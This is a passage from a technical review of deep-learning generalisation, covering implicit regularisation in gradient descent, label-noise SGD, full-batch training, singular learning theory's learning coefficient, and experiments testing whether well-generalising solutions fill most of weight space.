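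Those two minima compute the same function, but in larger networks the choice of minimum can matter. Barrett and Dherin found that higher learning rates went with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy, and that adding the penalty to the loss improved a ResNet on CIFAR-10. This is evidence that the penalty can help, but not that ordinary training supplies enough of it to matter. The approximation also requires a moderate learning rate, a range that Barrett and Dherin believed overlaps substantially with normal practice. But when Cohen and colleagues tested the modified loss against their central flow, it improved only slightly on plain gradient flow below the edge of stability and failed at the edge. Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises at the edge, so the modified loss misses the larger effect of the learning rate.

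Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a similar result for small batches. If one pass through the data uses m batches, and L_k is the loss on batch k, the modified loss is

L + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇L_k‖².

This penalises large gradients on the separate batches, so it also discourages solutions where the batches' gradients point in different directions. The result describes the average over all orders of the batches and assumes that ηm, the learning rate times the number of batches, is small. Smith and colleagues call this assumption an extreme approximation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 390 batches, both common for CIFAR-10, ηm is 39. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to Adam.

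### How noise moves the weights along a valley

Noise can keep the weights moving after the network fits its training data. The best-understood case is label noise, in which the engineer adds a fresh random number to each label at every step. In the two-weight network, the error r includes this random number, so r² averages at least the noise variance σ², and a² − b² keeps shrinking. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, it shrinks by at least one part in 10,000 per step on average. The weights jitter across the valley of solutions while drifting along it towards (1, 1).

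The same thing happens in larger networks, for much the same reason that the swings at the edge of stability reduce sharpness. Jitter across a valley produces a small average push towards places where the valley's walls are less steep. Nothing pulls the weights back along the valley floor, so these pushes accumulate. The drift per step is proportional to η², so a substantial move takes on the order of 1/η² steps.

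In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied training with squared error and label noise. They proved that a solution that fits the data exactly attracts the weights only if no nearby exact solution has a smaller Hessian trace. The proof assumes bounded, independent noise and a model with bounded derivatives up to third order.

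Blanc and colleagues also showed that the drift can change the function a network computes, which it can't do in the two-weight network. They fitted two-layer ReLU networks to 12 points on a plane. The fitted curves differed considerably between random initialisations without label noise, but when it was added, the networks learned simple curves that bent no more often than the points required.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the theory beyond the neighbourhood of one solution. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. For small learning rates the penalty is ησ²/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian, where η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. Higher learning rates and smaller batches therefore strengthen it.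 The theorem assumes a smooth model, a starting point near an exact solution, a learning rate clearly below the ceiling, and a gradient that does not become too small relative to the loss near a minimum. A stationary point is any point where the penalised loss has zero slope, so it need not be the flattest solution.

In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) allow noise of any shape, but only in the limit where the learning rate η goes to zero and the number of steps grows as 1/η². They assume the minima form a smooth surface with the same number of curved directions at every point. For label noise, the drift again lowers the trace. They apply this result to a linear model whose coefficients are built from products of weights and in which only κ of the d inputs matter. SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ ln d examples to learn the rule, whereas gradient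 descent from certain large initial weights needs on the order of d. Ignoring constants, if ten inputs out of a million matter, that is about 140 examples compared with a million.

These theorems don't carry over directly to ordinary training, where the only noise comes from the choice of batches. That noise vanishes once the loss on every example is zero, and SGD stops. Damian and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks with zero training loss on CIFAR-10 but only 76% or 48% test accuracy, then continued training them while flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The networks moved to flatter minima. Those that started at 76% matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and those that started at 48% came within one percentage point of it.

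Batch noise can still have an effect before the loss reaches zero, or when weight decay keeps the loss above zero, as D'Angelo and colleagues proposed. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) argued in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* that this noise is strongest in steep directions and so drives the weights out of narrow basins. They trained a network with 1,320 weights to tell aeroplanes from cars. On average, SGD found wider minima than a version whose noise was equally strong but uncorrelated between weights. Their measure of width left out many of the Hessian's eigenvalues because they were too close to zero to measure reliably.

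### Training without noise

If gradient noise were essential, full-batch training should generalise worse than SGD, however well it is tuned. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to match SGD with full-batch training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. The table shows mean validation accuracy over five runs.

| Training | Steps | Accuracy (%) |
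|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, 300 passes through the data | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training and a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 128 images | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Clipping and penalty, blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which limits how far the weights move in one step. The penalty is the one Smith and colleagues derived, computed on fixed blocks of images instead of random batches. The runs with the penalty also used twice the learning rate, but doubling the rate without the penalty gave only 93.75%, so the penalty added just under two points. Longer training and clipping closed about 18 of the 20 points between full-batch training and SGD, so most of the gap came from optimisation. Adding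 the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if small batches already impose that penalty.

These runs still used random flips and crops of the images. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness by creating ten altered copies of each image in advance and training on the fixed set. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same images. With no augmentation at all, full-batch training reached 89.17% and a retuned SGD reached 90.07%.

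Gradient noise is not necessary for good generalisation, at least on this benchmark. It may still give ordinary training the preference that the penalty adds explicitly. It is less clear whether that preference helps generalisation by favouring flatter regions. The loss rose more slowly along a random direction around the networks trained with clipping and the penalty, but adding sharpness-aware minimisation to full-batch training brought no significant gain.

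### Estimating a hidden penalty from the weights

Theorists can derive implicit penalties only for fairly simple training procedures. Rudoler and colleagues instead estimate them from trained networks, by finding the penalty whose gradient best cancels the gradient of the loss. They choose a family of penalties, such as c‖w‖² with an unknown coefficient c. Each weight gives one equation, and a least-squares fit finds the best c. The method can also use the path of training, by comparing each actual step with the step that the loss alone would produce. Used this way, it recovered the coefficient that Barrett and Dherin had derived.

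Another test used early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. In linear regression starting from zero weights, stopping after t steps is known to give the same solution as a particular quadratic penalty, which weakens as t grows. For a model with ten weights, this penalty has 55 unknown coefficients, and one trained model supplies only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the full penalty using models trained on ten different data sets. With a single model, they could fit only a simplified penalty with ten coefficients, which differed from the correct one. Yet retraining with the simplified penalty in place of early stopping gave the same weights. A penalty can therefore reproduce a trained model without being the one the original procedure implies.

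The method worked less well with dropout. Rudoler and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers at various dropout rates and fitted a penalty on squared weights. In narrow networks the fitted coefficient rose steeply at high dropout rates, but the penalty accounted for only a small part of the remaining loss gradient. Networks retrained with the penalty instead of dropout did not match the dropout-trained networks' test performance.

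A poor fit like this can mean the researcher chose the wrong family of penalties. The method also can't reliably distinguish penalties whose gradients are similar. In some cases there may be no fixed penalty to find. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which ordinary minibatch SGD circles forever among solutions, which it could not do if every step lowered the same penalty.

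## How large is a basin whose bottom is flat in many directions?

The chance that a posterior sample lands in a basin depends on the basin's volume. Neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures this volume. Curvature determines it only if the loss is curved in every direction, and the loss of a neural network usually isn't.

### Why the determinant fails

Suppose a network has two weights, and the basin has curvatures h₁ and h₂ along them. The region where the loss is less than ε above its minimum is an ellipse with area 2πε/√(h₁h₂). For d weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H), where the determinant det H is the product of the d curvatures. With h₁ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the area is about 0.06 if h₂ = 1 and about 6 if h₂ = 0.0001. If h₂ = 0, the formula gives an infinite area whatever h₁ is.

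The formula fails because zero curvature doesn't determine how fast the loss rises further out. The function w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, and so does a constant function. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) therefore argues that second derivatives are not enough at a degenerate minimum, meaning one where at least one curvature is zero.

Rescaling gives every ReLU network some flat directions. Others come from weights that don't affect the network's outputs on the data at hand. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that their validation set of handwritten digits never used several pixels, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the loss on that set.

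### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with degenerate minima. Two simple loss functions show the main idea. Each has two weights, which lie between −1 and 1, and has its minimum at the origin.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region with loss below ε is a disc with area πε. For w₁²w₂², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the region is a cross that runs along both axes. Within the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the cross has area 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

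| ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 | 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | 10,000 |

Every second derivative of w₁²w₂² is zero at the origin, so the Hessian there contains no information about this area.

Watanabe proved that, as ε approaches zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. A basin with a smaller λ shrinks more slowly as the allowed loss falls. If the loss is curved in all d directions, λ is d/2, but at a degenerate minimum it can be much smaller. The theorem requires an analytic loss, which means a power series describes it around every point. ReLU networks don't strictly meet this condition.

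In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues applied the definition to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. They proved that this local λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues does not affect it. For example, in the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

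Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that the number of curved directions at a minimum is at most 2λ. A basin with a small λ therefore has few curved directions, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, if the loss is the sum of w⁴ over a million weights, it has no curvature at its minimum, but λ is 250,000.

### The free-energy formula

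The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral over that region of the prior times e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. The region's free energy F is the negative logarithm of that integral, so a region with lower free energy has higher posterior probability.

The volume law gives an approximation to F. Raising the average loss by 1/n divides the likelihood by e, so most of a basin's probability comes from weights within about 1/n of its minimum loss. Those weights occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ). Multiplying by e^(−nL) and taking the negative logarithm gives, to leading order,

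F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The prior drops out of these terms, because a smooth prior that is positive near the minimum only adds a constant.

The preferred basin can change as the data grow. Suppose basin A has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 20, and basin B has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, F is about 1,284 for A and 1,461 for B, so the posterior strongly favours A, which fits less well but is larger. With 100,000 examples, F is about 11,230 for A and 10,576 for B, so the posterior favours B. The preference switches at about 31,000 examples. When two basins have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the smaller λ, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

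The same coefficient, λ, controls how well a Bayesian learner generalises. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected excess loss on new data as λ/n, to leading order. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 per example, however many weights the model has. This helps explain how a model with far more weights than examples could generalise. The result holds for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover SGD.

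Muta and Imaizumi note that the evidence linking the local λ to generalisation in ordinarily trained networks had been empirical. As a step towards a theorem, they bound the number of distinguishable loss functions that weights near a best possible solution can produce. The bound depends on λ but not explicitly on the number of weights. It holds only near such a solution, and only for differences between loss functions above a certain size.

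All these formulas also describe the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that at finite n the errors could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. For example, a weight between −1 and 1 that adds 0.000001 × w² to the loss contributes a full ½ to λ. But with far fewer than a million examples, the data hardly constrain this weight, so its direction is effectively flat. The constant c could also matter more than λ ln n when millions of weights contribute to it.

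### Estimating λ in trained networks

An exact value of λ is out of reach for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near the trained weights w\* and measuring how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*).

The samples come from a density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²). The setting β controls how strongly the loss confines the samples, and its recommended value in theory is 1/ln n. The setting γ pulls the samples towards w\*, so that they stay in one basin. In practice the sampler takes noisy gradient steps on small batches, as Wenzel and colleagues did.

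A quadratic basin shows what this measures. A direction with curvature h contributes

½ × h/(h + γ/(nβ))

to the estimate, so the total is half the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues proposed, with γ/(nβ) in place of the decay coefficient. It therefore depends on the settings whenever many directions have curvatures near γ/(nβ).

Lau and colleagues got accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the exact values are known. These networks have no nonlinear units, so they only multiply their input by a series of matrices. The researchers also trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. These settings also change other things, so the experiment doesn't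 show that a lower λ caused the improvement.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divided transformer training into stages according to changes in the estimated λ. Most of the stages coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks with a higher estimated λ are harder to compress. The researchers rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at various points in training, more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated λ, with R² of at least 0.98. But both quantities rise as training continues, so a shared trend could account for much of the correlation.

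### How far to trust the estimates

For the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, the estimates were only in the hundreds. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. They used γ = 300 and nβ = 30; the recommended β was too small for stable sampling. With these settings, a direction with a curvature of 10 in a quadratic basin counts only half as much as a very steep one, and much flatter directions hardly count, which may be part of the reason the estimates are so low. The researchers advise comparing estimates only within one model, with the same settings throughout.

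*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) re-estimated λ for a single trained model while changing only the sampler settings. It found a log-linear relationship between the estimate and γ, so an estimate of λ means little without the sampler settings used to produce it.

The sampling isn't guaranteed to be accurate either. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the standard convergence theorems rest on assumptions that fail even for deep linear networks. When they compared five samplers on such networks, those that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of settings and ranked networks by λ more reliably. The basic sampler consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima. On a small transformer, where the true value is unknown, it could return plausible but inaccurate estimates if the steps were too large. Estimates of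 how λ changes during a single training run are better supported than estimates of its absolute value.

### The chance of hitting a trained network at random

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume itself instead of its exponent. They estimated the probability that weights drawn from a network's initial distribution would land next to its trained weights and behave almost identically, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities) of less than 0.01. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, their estimate was one in 10^360,000,000.

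Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume by picking random directions from the trained weights and measuring how far the network can move in each before its predictions change too much. With N weights, the volume depends on the average of the Nth powers of these distances. A few directions with very long distances dominate that average, and random sampling almost never finds them. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but a typical one is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, using the gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores.

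They say it is unclear how close the improved estimate is to the true probability. The estimate amounts to about 12 decimal digits per weight, but an ordinary 32-bit number stores only about seven. Either the true probability is much higher, or many trained weights lie far outside the likely range of the initial distribution.

Comparing networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was the larger of the two until about 30,000 steps, when its overfitting became pronounced. This is consistent with the idea that networks that generalise badly occupy less of weight space. But learning to make mistakes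 on particular images is a different task from memorising random labels, and each measured volume surrounds a single network, not all the solutions that generalise.

One of Scherlis and Belrose's results appears to conflict with singular learning theory. As they lowered the allowed divergence ε, the volume shrank at a rate of about ε^(N/2), where N is the number of weights, as if every direction were curved. They suggest that using KL divergence instead of the loss, or the Gaussian initial distribution, hides the flat directions. The method could also produce this exponent by itself. Almost any random direction has a component along some curved direction, so the distance to the boundary shrinks like √ε. Raising that distance to the power N gives ε^(N/2) even in a degenerate basin.

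### What the theory leaves unexplained

Even if the volumes and the formula were exactly right, they would show how a prior over weights turns into a preference among functions, but not why the preferred functions suit real data. This is the main complaint of Skalse (2023) in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A Bayesian learner generalises well on problems that its own prior makes likely, so the theorem is of little use unless that prior makes real problems likely. Skalse adds that classical theory already explains good generalisation from unlimited data.

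Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest λ, so the learner would be more likely to learn it than simpler polynomials that fit equally well. But λ seems to be 5/2 for every polynomial, because each of the five coefficients depends on its own weights and adds ½ to λ whether or not it is zero. The multiplicity would then favour the constant over x⁴.

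The argument still holds even though this example fails, as a learner with a single weight v shows. Suppose it computes (1 − v³)x², which is x² at v = 0 and zero everywhere at v = 1. If the coefficient of x² may be off by up to 0.001, v can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 for the function x², but must be within about 0.0003 of 1 for the zero function. The exponent λ is 1/6 for x² and ½ for the zero function. So the theory correctly predicts that this learner favours x², although most people would call the zero function simpler.

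Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, accepted in the discussion of the post that such learners exist. He replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting of the weights within a particular model, not the length of a program. The same function can therefore have a low λ in one model and a high λ in another.

Murfet also separated the question of how models with too many weights can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks do so on natural data. Murfet thought the theory was close to answering the first, apart from gaps such as the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling, but far from answering the second. Murfet agreed that some expository writing had misled readers about the second.

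But Murfet argued that the theory still narrows the problem. It predicts that a network drawn from the posterior has an expected loss on new data of roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the lowest loss available in that region and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. This reduces the problem to explaining why networks trained on natural data have low L₀, λ and ν. Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial and that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but thought it more promising to study directly which functions random weights produce.

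## Do solutions that generalise fill most of the weight space?

The volume hypothesis holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. If so, gradient descent doesn't need a bias of its own towards good solutions, since almost any method of fitting the data would find one. The volume of a single basin doesn't show how common good solutions are, because a network usually has countless other ways to fit the same data.

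Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) proposed an early form of this idea in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained the image network VGG13 with eleven gradient-based optimisers and two gradient-free ones. Some worked better than others, but all thirteen produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model. The team therefore attributed generalisation mostly to the geometry of the loss and less to the choice of optimiser.

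### Drawing weights until they fit

Guess and Check tests the hypothesis directly by drawing random weights, without gradient descent, until a setting fits the training data. Unbounded weight space has infinite volume, so experimenters draw the weights from a box or a Gaussian. The probability of returning a given function is that function's posterior probability under the prior P(f), so the average test accuracy of many such networks is an average over the whole volume of solutions. If SGD does no better on the same architecture, the architecture explains the generalisation, whereas any improvement must come from the optimiser.

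The drawback is the number of draws needed. If a random network labelled each of n examples by an independent coin flip, one draw in 2^n would fit, which for 32 examples is one in 4.3 billion. Real networks produce some labellings more often than others, so the odds are often better than this, but the number of draws still grows exponentially with n. Researchers have therefore run Guess and Check only on tiny training sets and approximated it on larger ones.

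### Does SGD sample from the posterior?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used such an approximation in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 held-out images, so there were about 10^30 possible functions.

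To estimate how often SGD reaches each function, they trained a million networks from different random weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the held-out images occurred. For random sampling, they used a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances depend only on the architecture and the images. With squared error, this distribution can be conditioned on the training labels exactly, using algebra. They drew a million sets of outputs for the held-out images from the conditioned distribution and used the sign of each output as its label.

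The two methods agreed closely. Average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the probabilities that the two methods gave each of these functions usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. On MNIST, the agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. They concluded that the bias of the random network, rather than any special property of SGD, is the main reason for generalisation.

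The match is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Both methods made about two mistakes per hundred images, and Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a particular labelling of all 100 images was therefore close to a product of one probability per image. So the two methods gave similar probabilities for hundreds of functions largely because each image was about as hard for one method as for the other.

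The Gaussian process is the larger weakness. It describes random sampling exactly only at infinite width, where the covariances that determine how one image's label affects another's are fixed in advance. A finite network can learn from the data which features matter. The experiment therefore compares finite networks trained by SGD with infinite networks sampled at random, and doesn't show how finite networks sampled at random would do. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to keep this difference small, but another of their results gives reason for caution about infinite-width theories. When they sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network, the functions they found accounted for only 65.8% of the real SGD runs.

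The agreement also depends on clean labels. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels, the trained networks' error rose to 13.4%, while the Gaussian process's error was only 5.8%. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the random samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs.

### Why an optimiser might follow volume

One argument for expecting SGD to resemble random sampling comes from physics. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if gradient noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would behave like a particle jostled by heat. At the right temperature, it would sample from the posterior and so favour minima whose surrounding regions have high posterior probability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes the more local claim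 that SGD with a constant learning rate ends up bouncing around an optimum, and that with suitable settings its spread there approximates the posterior.

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and a particle may need an extremely long time to settle into its final distribution. The networks in the MNIST experiment stopped training as soon as they fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues therefore prefer an argument that doesn't require equilibrium. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If the volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes probably also have larger basins, because other influences on training are too weak to reverse such large differences. They compare this with the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that random sequences produce most often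 also tend to evolve first.

This argument fits the experiment with random labels, where noise in the labels made the posterior much less concentrated on a few functions and the optimiser's results no longer matched it. But the argument is only a heuristic, and grokking may be a counterexample. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found that generalising solutions had an especially large volume advantage in networks that grok, yet gradient-based optimisers first got stuck in solutions that did not generalise. They compare this to a liquid that cools too quickly and freezes into a glass. An optimiser they designed to explore by volume avoided this delay and found generalising solutions with large weight norms.

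### Guess and Check with up to 32 examples

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) named the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* and ran Guess and Check on real networks. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training examples. They drew each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1. The network could fit all the training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training data did not guarantee good test performance. Yet the solutions found by random guessing scored about as well as those found by SGD.

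That result depended on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. They normalised each layer before computing the loss, so that larger weights alone could not lower it, and compared random and trained networks only within the same narrow range of normalised loss. They acknowledge that without this matching, SGD would do much better, because most random solutions have a higher loss.

Matching networks by normalised loss removes much of what the hypothesis is about. A low normalised loss corresponds roughly to large margins, meaning that the training examples lie far from the decision boundary. If SGD tends to find networks with large margins and random sampling doesn't, that is an implicit bias of SGD. Agreement between networks with equal losses shows at most that SGD has no advantage beyond this bias.

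Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that initial weights between −1 and 1 are too large for SGD. They make the outputs so large that the loss is almost zero once the network classifies every example correctly, so the gradients vanish and training effectively stops. This doesn't affect Guess and Check, because multiplying a layer by a constant does not change which class scores higher.

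Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, producing 2,000 networks with each method. Starting from the original weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With the smaller initial weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, and Guess and Check did not improve. They also scaled random solutions in the standard way and used them as starting points for SGD. Further training improved almost all of them, although they already fitted every training example.

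So in this setting, networks as good as those SGD finds fill only a small part of the volume of solutions. But the typical random solution still scores about 33 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and SGD adds another 13 or 14. On this task the architecture accounts for most of why a network generalises at all, though the optimiser still cuts the error from about 17% to 4%.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. Widening the layers improved SGD but barely changed Guess and Check or the probability that a random network fits the data. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse, and SGD got worse or stayed the same, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts in general, since these training sets had at most 32 examples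 and deep networks do well with more data.

### Measuring volume with molecular simulation

Other researchers borrowed tools from statistical physics to study larger training sets. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of states, or of their volume. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, a 2022 paper, used this approach on a small fully connected network that learned to classify points on spirals. Among solutions with no training error, those with the highest entropy had very high test accuracy, which increased with the network's depth.

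Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to four kinds of task in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*. They treated the weights as particles moving under simulated forces and estimated the entropy for each combination of training loss and test performance. At each training loss, the test performance with the highest entropy is what random sampling would typically give. They compared this with the average test performance over many SGD runs.

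On predicting house prices, with 730 training examples and 6,661 weights, typical random solutions had a clearly lower test loss than networks trained with SGD. They were also generally more accurate on MNIST, with 250 training images and 362 weights. On predicting a property of polymers from their chemical formulas, they were slightly better than the trained networks or about equal. Yang and colleagues conclude that solutions that generalise occupy more of weight space at low training loss.

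The advantage shrank as networks became wider. On a spiral regression task with 250 training points, it was clear with 30 units per hidden layer but had disappeared with 1,000, which gave the network more than a million weights. Widening favoured the optimiser here, as in the Guess and Check experiments. The result for small networks may therefore be weak evidence about the very large ones that made generalisation puzzling.

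### Counting binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two sides disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. They tested ten-class training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has exactly 2^N possible settings, and measuring volume means counting settings.

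Their base network had 75,958 weights, so nobody could check every setting. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count states whose numbers differ by many orders of magnitude. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts by assuming that g is the same everywhere and then corrects this estimate during a random walk:

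1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine) and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and start counting visits again.

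Common pairs get more visits at first, so their estimates grow and the walk then accepts moves to them less often. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Gradually shrinking the factor f refines the estimates until the changes are negligible. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the slowest case took 645 hours. To save time, they searched only a ten-point range of test accuracies, chosen to include the peak.

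Among settings that fit all the training data, the number of networks fell steeply on either side of the peak. Guess and Check would therefore almost always return a network with a test accuracy near the peak. The table compares that accuracy with the average accuracy of full-batch gradient descent, in per cent. (The gradient runs used Adam and a technique for training binary weights.)

| Data and network | 30 examples: random, gradient | 300 examples: random, gradient | 600 examples: random, gradient |
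|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 58.7 | 66.6, 83.2 | 75.0, 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 55.2 | 70.5, 78.8 | 72.9, 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 59.5 | 68.7, 84.1 | 77.1, 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 58.8 | 62.1, 76.5 | 67.3, 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 53.6 | 61.5, 72.8 | 65.6, 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 61.2 | 62.0, 77.5 | 68.1, 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in all six cases, but for the deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. When Pakman and colleagues trained with small batches instead, the gap rose slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases. Accuracies varied by several points between runs in many of these cases, so the small rises may be chance.

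They interpret the results as a transition from small training sets, where the optimiser matters most, to larger ones, where the architecture increasingly determines the outcome. The table supports a weaker conclusion. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so error rates are also useful. With 30 examples from MNIST, the base network's random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the relative advantage of gradient descent grew on one data set and shrank on the other. In every row, random solutions with 600 examples also did worse than gradient descent with 300.

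Data size cannot fully explain the earlier disagreement either. In the molecular simulation on MNIST, which used 250 training images, random solutions generally did better than SGD. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues found them 6.5 to 14.9 points behind. The simulated network had 362 continuous weights, while theirs had at least 75,958 binary ones. This difference in size could plausibly explain the disagreement, because the advantage of random solutions shrank as width increased in the simulations. But the binary networks don't show the same pattern, since doubling the width of the base network's hidden layer left the gap about the same or slightly larger in some cases and reduced it in others.

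Full-batch gradient descent did at least as well as small-batch training in most of these cases, so gradient noise probably does not explain the optimiser's advantage here. This agrees with what Geiping and colleagues found when they trained without noise.

### When a narrow network could have produced the labels

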